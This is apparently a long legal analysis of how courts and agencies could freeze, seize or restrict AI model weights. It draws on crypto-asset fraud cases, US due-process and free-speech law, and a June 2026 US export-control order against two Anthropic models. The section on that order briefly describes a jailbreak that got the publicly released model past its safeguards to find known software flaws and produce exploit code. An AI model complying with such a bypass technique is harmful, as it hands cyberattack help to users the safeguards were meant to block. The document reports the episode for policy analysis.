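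Fabrizio D'Aloia lost about £2.5 million in stablecoins through a fake investment website that he thought belonged to a company associated with the American broker TD Ameritrade. CMS's *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* reports that on 24 June 2022 the High Court let him serve court documents on the unknown fraudsters through a non-fungible token, a unique blockchain entry that he could send to their wallets. Wyatt and Whitehouse (2024), in *D'Aloia*, describe this as the first reported case to approve the method. It gives notice to someone whose name and address are unknown, but it doesn't stop them from moving the coins.

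In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, almost all the money D'Aloia was pursuing had been withdrawn more than three months before he contacted his solicitors, according to the trial judgment (Farnhill, 2024). On 10 January 2022, he sent the fraudsters almost a million of Tether's stablecoins, which stayed in the first wallet for 38 days. The fraudsters then made twelve transfers in less than 23 hours, mixing his coins with others. On 21 February, 400,000 coins reached a customer's wallet at Bitkub, a Thai exchange, which moved them into its pool five minutes later. The customer converted them to Thai baht and had withdrawn almost everything by 24 February. D'Aloia first contacted his solicitors on 1 June, two days after making another payment to the fraudsters.

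He sued Bitkub, arguing that 46,291 of the 400,000 coins were his. Farnhill criticized the exchange because its systems should have blocked the customer's account several times. The customer had declared a monthly income of less than 30,000 baht but withdrew 33 million in three days. Bitkub could not explain why the withdrawals went ahead, and Farnhill held that it could not rely on having acted in good faith.

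D'Aloia still lost, because he could not prove that any of his coins had reached that wallet. When a wallet holds several people's coins, the ledger shows how much leaves but not whose coins they were, so an investigator needs a consistent rule to assign them. D'Aloia's expert said in his report that he had treated the first coins in as the first coins out, but he had used another method and gave inconsistent accounts of it. Tether may have had records that would have settled the question, but there was no evidence that anyone had tried to use them.

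Farnhill did decide that the stablecoins were property, apparently the first time an English judge had needed to settle the point at trial.

### One coin, many copies

The theft in *CLM* began when someone copied a secret. Afterwards, both the owner and the thief could sign transfers, but only one of them could spend the coins, because the network rejects a second attempt to spend the same coin. This makes a freeze effective, since nobody can spend 96 bitcoins elsewhere if an exchange blocks them.

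Unlike cryptocurrency, a file can be duplicated. If a thief copies a developer's weights and gives them to ten other people, there are twelve working sets, including the developer's own. A court that freezes one set leaves the other eleven usable. The developer's logs may show the first copy leaving its systems, but no public ledger shows where the thief sent it next.

A partial freeze is also less useful for model weights than for cryptocurrency. The insurer in *AA* obtained an order over 88 per cent of its ransom, and recovering that share would have repaired most of its loss. Freezing 88 per cent of the stolen copies of a model would achieve much less, since anyone with a remaining copy could make more. If a court has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each of ten copies, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of stopping all ten.

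Late orders to freeze model weights are less effective for the same reason. The claimant in *CLM* found coins at exchanges more than three months after the theft, and a freeze could still save them. After three months, a freeze on one copy of a stolen model might only prompt the other holders to hide theirs.

Freezing weights compares better with freezing cryptocurrency when no one has yet made an unauthorised copy. The court can then address its order to one known holder, and the order need not stop that holder from using the model, whereas a person whose coins are frozen can't spend them at all.

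### Whether information can be property

English law had dealt with copied information long before cryptocurrency. In *Oxford v Moss* (1978), an engineering student at Liverpool University obtained the proof of an examination paper, intending to read it and give it back. Prosecutors charged him with stealing the confidential information, but the court held that the information was not property that could be stolen. The university still had the questions but could no longer use the examination.

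In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), Your Response managed a subscriber database for Datateam, a magazine publisher, and refused to hand it over until Datateam paid its fees. A garage can keep a car in this way until the owner pays for repairs. The Court of Appeal held that Your Response had no such right over an electronic database, because nobody can possess one in the legal sense. Lord Justice Moore-Bick saw a "powerful case" for recognising a third kind of property, but did not think the court was free to do so.

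The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* removed that obstacle on 2 December 2025. Its one substantive section provides that a thing is not prevented from being property merely because nobody can possess it and it is not a right enforceable by suing. The Law Commission's draft had gone further, describing such things as "capable of being" property.

The Act does not mention bitcoin or files. Judges must decide which things qualify, what rights their owners have and what remedies are available. The Law Commission expected that some old remedies would not apply. For example, if a thief "burned" a coin by sending it to an address that nobody can use, the owner could not sue for conversion, the usual claim when someone takes or destroys goods.

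The Law Commission also gave judges a guide to what should qualify. It asked whether a thing is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it prevents others from making equivalent use of it at the same time. A cryptocurrency coin meets this test, but most digital files do not. *Let's make it official*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, gives a file on a hard drive as an example of something non-rivalrous.

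Weights would therefore probably not qualify, even if they are valuable and their developer keeps everyone else out. Farnhill accepted that confidential information can be valuable without being property. The Law Commission's *Digital Assets* (2025), a summary of the report behind the Act, distinguishes rivalrousness from the ability to exclude others, and two people could use the same file at once even if it is well guarded.

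The summary says digital files cannot attract property rights "as currently designed", and JD Supra's *What is the Law Commission and why does their opinion count?* notes that the Commission thought future program files might meet its criteria. A developer might, for instance, encrypt its weights so that they ran only on one machine with a unique key, then argue that the weights were rivalrous. But a judge might decide that the rivalrous thing was the machine or the key, and the argument would fail once someone extracted an unencrypted copy.

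Recognising weights as property would also have a limited effect. A developer can already seek an injunction to protect its confidential information, as Bloomsbury did, and it owns the physical drives that hold the weights. A regulator would gain no claim, because it owns neither the weights nor the drives.

### What carries over to weights

The *Bloomsbury* order is a better precedent for stolen weights than the cryptocurrency cases because it was about copies. A developer could seek an order against everyone who took part in the theft or knowingly received the files. The order would have to describe these people carefully. If the thief had put the weights on a public site, an order against everyone who downloaded them might cover thousands of people who didn't know the files were stolen. Serving the order would also be harder than in the cryptocurrency cases. D'Aloia could send a token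 to a wallet, but a file has no address, so the developer would need an email account or a profile on a hosting site to send the order to.

Disclosure orders should also work well for model weights. A hosting company may know who opened an account and who paid for it, much as the exchanges in *CLM* did. The order should also require the company to disclose which other accounts received the files, since each may hold a complete copy. The court could block transfers out of the account at the same time, but Bitkub's conduct shows that an automatic block is of little use if the company lifts it without investigating.

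A thief with enough hardware could avoid these companies altogether by running the stolen model privately and never selling anything, while a coin thief usually has to use an exchange to profit. A thief without the hardware would have to rent it, and a court could direct an order at the company renting it out. But a court could not have a developer disable stolen weights the way Tether can disable a coin wherever it is, because the developer has no way to switch off an ordinary copy on someone else's machine.

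## What the US Constitution requires when the state acts before a hearing

An American developer whose weights the government froze would probably challenge the order under the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. The U.S. Supreme Court reads "property" broadly in this context, to include the right to keep possessing and using a thing, and even a driver's licence. In England, by contrast, files might not count as property. Due process normally requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes their property. The Court has set out exceptions to this rule in cases about kitchen appliances, spoiled poultry and a yacht.

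### A hearing normally comes first

Margarita Fuentes of Florida bought a gas stove and a stereo from Firestone on instalments, for about $500 plus a finance charge. She had paid for more than a year and owed about $200 when she and the company got into a dispute over repairs to the stove. Firestone filled in forms, a court clerk stamped them, and later that day a deputy sheriff took the stove and the stereo. Nobody had checked whether Firestone was entitled to them. In a companion case from Pennsylvania, a deputy sheriff who knew the procedure had used it against his former wife to get an order to seize their son's clothes, furniture and toys.

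In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held 4–3 that both states' laws violated due process. Justice Stewart wrote that the hearing must come while it can still prevent the loss. Florida made Firestone post a bond worth twice the value of the goods, but he thought a bond showed only how strongly the company believed in its own case. He also wrote that a hearing was required even if the loss might last only three days.

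Stewart accepted that officials could sometimes seize property before a hearing. In the earlier cases that allowed it, the seizure was directly necessary to an important public interest, there was a special need to act very quickly, and a government official had decided under a narrowly drawn statute that the particular seizure was justified. Firestone's claim met none of these conditions. An agency trying to stop a dangerous model from leaving the country might meet all three, but only if Congress had already passed such a statute.

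Two years later, in *Mitchell v. W.T. Grant* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court retreated a little from *Fuentes*. Lawrence Mitchell owed a shop $574.17 on a refrigerator, stove, stereo and washing machine, and a New Orleans judge ordered a constable to seize them without warning Mitchell. The Court upheld the seizure by five votes to four. Justice White, who had dissented in *Fuentes*, wrote the majority opinion, and the two justices who had not taken part in that case joined him.

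White relied on the protections in Louisiana's procedure. A judge had to approve the seizure, and the shop had to swear to specific facts and post a bond. Mitchell could demand an immediate hearing, at which the shop had to prove its case or lose the order. The shop also had its own stake in the goods through a lien, a legal claim that lasted until Mitchell finished paying. The lien would lapse if he passed the goods to someone else, and White observed that notice might prompt a dishonest buyer to do that. He also thought a judge could decide fairly safely from documents whether someone had missed a payment.

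### Poultry and a yacht

The Court has given officials more freedom when they act to protect the public. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage warehouse so they could destroy the meat, which they believed had gone bad. The warehouse company refused to hand it over without a hearing. It argued that the poultry would keep for three months, which left plenty of time to find out whether it was rotten, and that destroying it would also destroy the evidence.

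In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city. Justice Peckham pointed out that someone would have to guard the barrels of food until the hearing, and that even a guard might not prevent their removal. He left it to the legislature to decide whether the danger justified acting before a hearing. The owner could sue the inspectors afterwards, and they would have to prove to a jury that the food was unfit to eat.

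The inspectors had also stopped all business at the warehouse until the company gave up the poultry. This seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible" to Peckham, although the company did not press the point. An agency that wanted one model's weights would be unwise to shut down the developer's other services to get them.

*Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974) is the closest of these cases to a transfer of weights. Pearson had leased a yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico, and the authorities found marijuana on board. The police later seized the yacht without notifying Pearson, which knew nothing about the drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the seizure, partly because it gave the local courts control over the yacht and partly because officials made the decision to seize, rather than a creditor who hoped to gain. The Court also reasoned that an owner with advance warning could sail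 a yacht to another jurisdiction, hide it or destroy it.

The authorities found the marijuana in early May 1972 but did not seize the yacht until 11 July, so it could have left at any time in those two months. The Court evidently cared more that a yacht can be moved than whether this one was about to leave. That reasoning helps a government that wants to freeze model weights, which are far easier to move than a yacht.

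### The three-part balance

The Court set out a general test in 1976, in a case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first giving him a full hearing. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the justices weighed three things:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the procedure will lead to a mistaken loss, and how much further safeguards would probably help;
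- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Mathews v. Eldridge* notes that a claimant who won at a later hearing would receive all the missed payments.

The U.S. Supreme Court adapted the test to a private dispute in *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991). John DiGiovanni, who was suing Brian Doehr for assault, asked to attach Doehr's house for $75,000 and supported the request with five one-sentence paragraphs. A judge approved it, which gave DiGiovanni a claim on the house that made it harder to sell or mortgage. Doehr could still live there, but the Court held that even a partial or temporary restriction on property requires due process. A freeze would therefore need to satisfy due process even if it let the developer keep running its model.

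The Court thought the risk of error was high because a judge cannot reliably work out what happened in a fight from one man's account. DiGiovanni also had no evidence that Doehr was about to sell or mortgage the house. The Court said that with such evidence, the hearing could have been held after the attachment.

Two years later the Court considered a house that the federal government itself had seized. In January 1985, police found about 89 pounds of marijuana in James Good's home in Hawaii. More than four years later, without telling Good, the government persuaded a magistrate that it had probable cause to confiscate the house and land. It then took control of the property and collected the $900 monthly rent from his tenants.

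In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government should have given Good a hearing before seizing his property. Justice Kennedy's opinion distinguished the yacht case because land "cannot abscond". The government could have filed a public notice to prevent a sale and, if it had evidence that Good would damage the house, asked for a restraining order. Under the opinion, officials can seize land without notice only if they show that such lesser measures would not be enough.

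### Two developers

Suppose a developer's network logs show that its engineers are sending the weights of a powerful model to a server abroad, and an agency asks a judge to freeze the weights without notifying the developer first. The developer has a large interest in its weights, but a freeze of a few days that lets it keep serving customers takes away only part of that interest. The logs are fairly good evidence that a transfer is under way.

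They are much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous or that the developer has no innocent reason for the transfer. A judge who has heard only the agency would be nearly as badly placed to decide those points as the judge in *Doehr*, and the SEC's mistake about DEBT Box's bank accounts shows that even financial records can mislead. But the agency has a very strong interest in acting quickly, because the copy could be complete before the developer's lawyers reached the courthouse. A court would probably allow the freeze if a hearing followed within days. A seizure would be harder to justify, because the agency would probably have to explain why a freeze was not enough.

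Suppose that another developer discovers the same dangerous abilities in its own model, reports them to the agency, cuts off outside access and answers every question. The agency would have a weaker case for acting without notice. It could still cite *Calero-Toledo*, because the files are just as easy to copy. But in both *Doehr* and *Good* the justices looked for some sign of what the particular owner would do, and this developer's conduct suggests that it would obey. Under the *Mathews* test, a telephone call would be a small burden on the agency and might prevent a serious mistake, such as stopping the developer from moving the weights to a safer data centre. The agency could ask for a written promise not to transfer the weights, or hold a hearing at a few hours' notice.

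Even a cooperative company can employ an engineer who would copy the files after learning of the hearing. To avoid warning the engineer while still giving the company a hearing, the agency could notify only a few executives, who could restrict access before telling anyone else.

Model weights are easy to move, which gives the government a reason to act before a hearing but doesn't show that the order will achieve anything. If a full copy has already reached a foreign server, the government would struggle to show that freezing the American copy was directly necessary to keep the model in the country.

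### Which later protections matter

The Court has no fixed list of protections that make up for the missing hearing. In *North American Cold Storage* it accepted a seizure with no judge, sworn statement or bond, because the owner could sue the inspectors. Such a lawsuit could compensate someone for 47 barrels of poultry, but no inspector could repay a developer that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

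A prompt hearing afterwards seems the most important protection. It was one reason the Louisiana law was upheld in *Mitchell*, and the lack of one helped lead the Court to strike down a Georgia law the following year. Louisiana's law also benefited from requiring a judge's approval and sworn, specific facts. But the yacht case suggests that officials acting under a statute do not always need a judge's approval first. If an agency can issue a freeze itself, a quick and genuine review afterwards matters more, so the review provisions in the 2026 bills are constitutionally important.

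Support for requiring a bond is weaker. Only four justices in *Doehr* would have required one in addition to a hearing or proof of urgency, and the majority left the question open. Those four also said a bond could not replace a hearing, because money may not make up for a lost sale or loan. Congress could therefore probably exempt an agency that regulates model weights from posting a bond, as it has exempted the SEC.

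### Whether taking a copy is a seizure

The Fourth Amendment separately forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Officials can get a search warrant without notifying the suspect. Stewart explained in *Fuentes* that his ruling did not change this, because a criminal with advance warning might destroy the evidence and because a warrant requires probable cause. Prosecutors with good evidence that someone was stealing weights could use the same procedure to seize that person's computers.

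But a warrant may not be enough if the government wants the weights for something other than evidence. In *Good*, the Court held that officials who take property to control it must satisfy both the Fourth Amendment and the due-process rule. An agency that took a developer's servers to stop anyone from running a model would be taking them for that purpose.

The law is less clear when agents copy the weights and leave the originals behind. The Supreme Court has defined a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), it held that a police officer who wrote down the serial numbers on a stereo had not seized anything. The owner of copied weights likewise keeps the originals and can go on using them.

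The developer could reply that possessing a secret file includes the power to keep others out of it, which the developer loses once the government has a copy. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether copying computer data is a seizure. The dispute may make little practical difference when agents have to search a private server to make the copy, because that search would normally require a warrant. A freeze looks more like a seizure under this definition than copying does, because it stops the owner from moving or selling the files.

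### Whether weights are speech

A freeze that stopped a developer from publishing its model would also raise a free-speech question. Under the First Amendment, courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that forbid speech before it happens. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the government can justify a classic prior restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. But the report, written by two researchers at AI-safety organisations, concludes that weights are probably not speech.

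The best precedents for the opposite view concern encryption. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, complained that the rules stopped him from teaching or publishing it. A federal judge in California agreed in 1996 that the licensing rules restrained his speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could similarly argue that it publishes weights so that other researchers can test its results and build on them.

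Mark and Scher answer that people can read source code but not weights. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and say that the appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to treat object code as speech. Nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one at a time, but engineers write the algorithms used to train and run models and discuss them with each other, so Mark and Scher expect courts to protect those algorithms.

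The comparison is persuasive, but *Bernstein* is weak support for it. The case was about source code, so it did not depend on object code, and Mark and Scher point out that the decision is not binding. Researchers study weights to find out how models work, but that does not make weights speech, any more than biologists' study of viruses makes a virus speech. A developer that published weights to make a point, perhaps alongside a paper about them, would have a better argument than one that sold them to a customer abroad.

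Even if weights are speech, the government might still restrict them. The court in *Junger* said that a program's capabilities matter when judges weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be expressive but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Mark and Scher also expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models, largely because its procedures would protect developers. An emergency order against one company would have fewer of those procedures and might be harder to defend.

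An agency might have to warn a developer before seizing model weights if a court put them in the same category as books. In *Fuentes*, Justice Stewart explained that search warrants need no prior hearing, but he cited a possible exception, *A Quantity of Books v. Kansas* (1964). In that case the Supreme Court overturned the seizure of paperbacks that Kansas considered obscene, because officials had not given the seller a hearing first.

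An agency could reduce the risk by freezing only the weights and leaving the developer free to publish its research and, in most cases, its code. It should also avoid shutting the model down unless it has to. Mark and Scher think courts will probably treat text that people produce with a language model as the users' own speech, so a shutdown could give those users a First Amendment complaint as well.

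## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a private letter to take two of Anthropic's AI models, among the most capable in the world, out of service. It did not seek a court's approval or give Anthropic a hearing. The department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and offered Fable to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses its safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*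 (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in Washington after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Late that evening, it withdrew both models from everyone.

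Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. A week later Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued the government. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos, and on 30 June he lifted the controls entirely. The public got Fable back the next day.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that gave users a working cyber weapon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when it refused.

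Serving officials disclosed less. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. At a House committee hearing in July, he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department.

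Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and this had turned up a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), written after Anthropic had studied Amazon's report, added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

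Anthropic was testing its own defence, but the government has published no evidence against it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the centre Kessler named tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

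Sacks's other claim, that Anthropic refused to act, is harder to judge. Anthropic did not mention any such request in either statement. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June when officials first raised the problem and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix it, in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). An agency has a better reason to act without warning if the developer has already refused a request. Anthropic fixed the problem within the next two weeks by training a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

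The two sides may also have been applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good answer only under the first test. Hoefer thinks the second test is more defensible than its critics admit, because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. But applying that test consistently would have required the government to restrict GPT-5.5 as well, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models.

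That difference in treatment made some observers suspect a grudge. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California called that designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A divided appeals court in Washington then sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), but neither ruling was about the export order.

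### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce telling one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, did not review this letter, and Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need their approval.

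Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nvidia received one as recently as 2025. A chip exporter can comply by cancelling a few orders, but Anthropic's letter covered almost everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident.

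Lutnick cited two authorities. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use. It concerns users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick applied it to all foreign nationals and did not identify any military-intelligence use. Commerce could answer that the regulation also covers diversion, since an innocent customer in Canada might pass something to a spy agency elsewhere, but that reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful product. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would fit the regulation much better than the jailbreak does, but Anthropic says officials never raised it.

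The second authority, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four House members argued that the same section requires interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce can identify such a technology. If they are right, Kessler's testimony that no interagency review took place or was required is close to an admission that Commerce skipped a required step.

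### Whether using a model exports it

U.S. export law might apply to an AI model in two ways. It covers sending or taking an item out of the country, and it also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second is called a "deemed export" because the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country.

A customer in Paris who asks Fable a question does not obviously fall under either. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border while the weights stay in the United States. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology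 remotely, which suggests that the House also thought existing law did not cover them.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce's letter treated remote access as a "release" of the model. But the department said in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access is not enough. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

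Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If answers can be used to train a rival model, then giving answers may release the technology. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code, which the deemed-export rule expressly excludes even though an engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to something like the source code. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it is a better argument for monitoring heavy users than for banning a person who asks one.

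Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might be an export, because the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This theory would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary for. The theory might support a ban on certain answers, roughly those that Anthropic's safeguards were already meant to block.

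### Why weights are a better fit

The legal problem is much simpler when someone sends the weights themselves abroad. The files are a definite item that moves from one country to another, and the recipient gets the working model. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls.

Giving a foreign engineer in California access to the files is probably a deemed export too. But a judge who accepted Mark and Scher's comparison of weights with object code might decide that the deemed-export rule does not cover weights. Sending the files abroad would still be an export. Barring foreign engineers could also exclude some of the people needed to make the model safer, as Rozenshtein warns. Lutnick's letter locked out such people at Anthropic for two weeks, until he exempted the company's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos.

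The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, added model weights to Commerce's list of controlled items under the number 4E091, except for weights that developers had published. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "stifled American innovation". A year later, Reddie wrote that Commerce does not enforce the entry.

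If a rule were in force, any developer that sent listed weights abroad without the necessary licence would break the law, even if the government did not know of the plan. Without such a rule, a developer generally needs a licence only if the destination, recipient or intended use is restricted for some other reason, or if Commerce has sent it a letter. To stop any other transfer, Commerce has to learn of it in advance and write to the right company in time. The rescission also weakened Commerce's position in June, because Commerce could not cite a standing rule that treated the models as controlled technology.

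### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion told the federal court in Washington that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

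Legion argued that the order exceeded every statute the government might rely on. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) lists the Export Control Reform Act among them. Another is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency but exempts "informational materials." Legion claimed that the exemption covers Fable and its answers. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this the most consequential argument because the doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February.

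These were sensible arguments. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A claim that the department had merely judged the evidence badly would probably fail.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. Commerce lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued, which left nothing for an injunction to stop. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they can continue if the government is free to do the same thing again. To argue that Commerce could reimpose the controls, Legion could cite Kessler's statement to the House committee that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

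HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating with the government may work better than suing it. Negotiating was faster for Anthropic, but its newest products were unavailable during the talks. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for its research. If a company cannot wait for a judge to rule, an agency can extract such promises with an order that might not survive in court.

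### What the order left alone

Lutnick's letter was very effective at stopping people from using a model. Hundreds of millions lost access within hours. He needed only to send the letter, whereas an English judge would have needed an applicant with a legal claim, and the SEC would have had to persuade a federal judge.

The order came in a letter on a Friday evening, and it worked because Anthropic obeyed. The company publicly disagreed with the order but also cut off American users, which the letter did not require. It had a market value of nearly a trillion dollars to protect and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A small company planning to leave the country might have reacted differently.

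The order also affected people who posed no plausible threat. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them. A similar letter might affect fewer such people, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information about users' nationality.

Lutnick did not set a date for a hearing after the shutdown either. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter changing or withdrawing it. Anthropic could apply for a licence through the department's website, but that same department had just imposed the ban. Under the Supreme Court's due-process cases, the lack of a hearing is probably a more serious weakness than the lack of warning.

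Copies of the weights were a secondary concern. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive forbade the company to send the models abroad or move them between or within foreign countries. But it apparently did not require Anthropic to count its copies, lock them down or report transfers inside the United States. Customers could also reach Fable through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a private letter to Anthropic would not notify those companies that they should block a transfer. This approach was reasonable if officials were worried about what users might do with Fable, but they would have needed a different order to address theft of the weights.

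### Temporary denial orders

Commerce already has a power that looks closer to a freeze, the temporary denial order, which takes away some or all of a person's right to export. Under 15 C.F.R. 766.24, the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement can issue one at the bureau's request without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 180 days, and Commerce can renew it.

The bureau must show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent" violation of the export rules. A violation is imminent if it is about to happen or if the circumstances make it likely, even if nobody knows when. The order must describe the expected violation and explain why Commerce acted without a hearing. The person affected can appeal to an administrative law judge at any time, but the order stays in force during the appeal. A senior Commerce official makes the final decision.

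This procedure is better than the one in Lutnick's letter because the official has to give reasons, the order has an end date, and the company can oppose a renewal. Denial orders are also public, and they forbid others to export for the person named or to help that person export. A cloud company that knew of one would therefore risk penalties if it moved the developer's weights to a data centre abroad. The assistant secretary can choose to deny only some export privileges, so the order could cover weight files without affecting the developer's foreign customers.

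Commerce can issue a denial order only if there is a violation to prevent. Suppose a developer plans to send its weights to a new subsidiary in Switzerland, and none of the restrictions on particular users or uses applies. Since Commerce no longer enforces the rule on weights, the transfer would probably break no law, leaving no basis for a denial order. Commerce would first have to create a licence requirement by sending an "is informed" letter, then show that the developer was likely to ignore it. It could deliver the letter and the order together, but it would need evidence that the developer planned to disobey a rule it had not yet seen. Messages about hiding the transfer from the government might be enough. If the weights were going to a blacklisted Chinese company, the transfer would already be illegal, and Commerce could issue the denial order without sending a letter first.

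Even a valid denial order would leave gaps. Like the June letter, it would not clearly stop a sale to another American company, which might have weaker security. It also might not stop a developer from posting its weights on an open website, which would make the model available worldwide. The export rules generally exclude software that is available to the public without restriction, so the developer could argue that posting the weights is publication and needs no licence.

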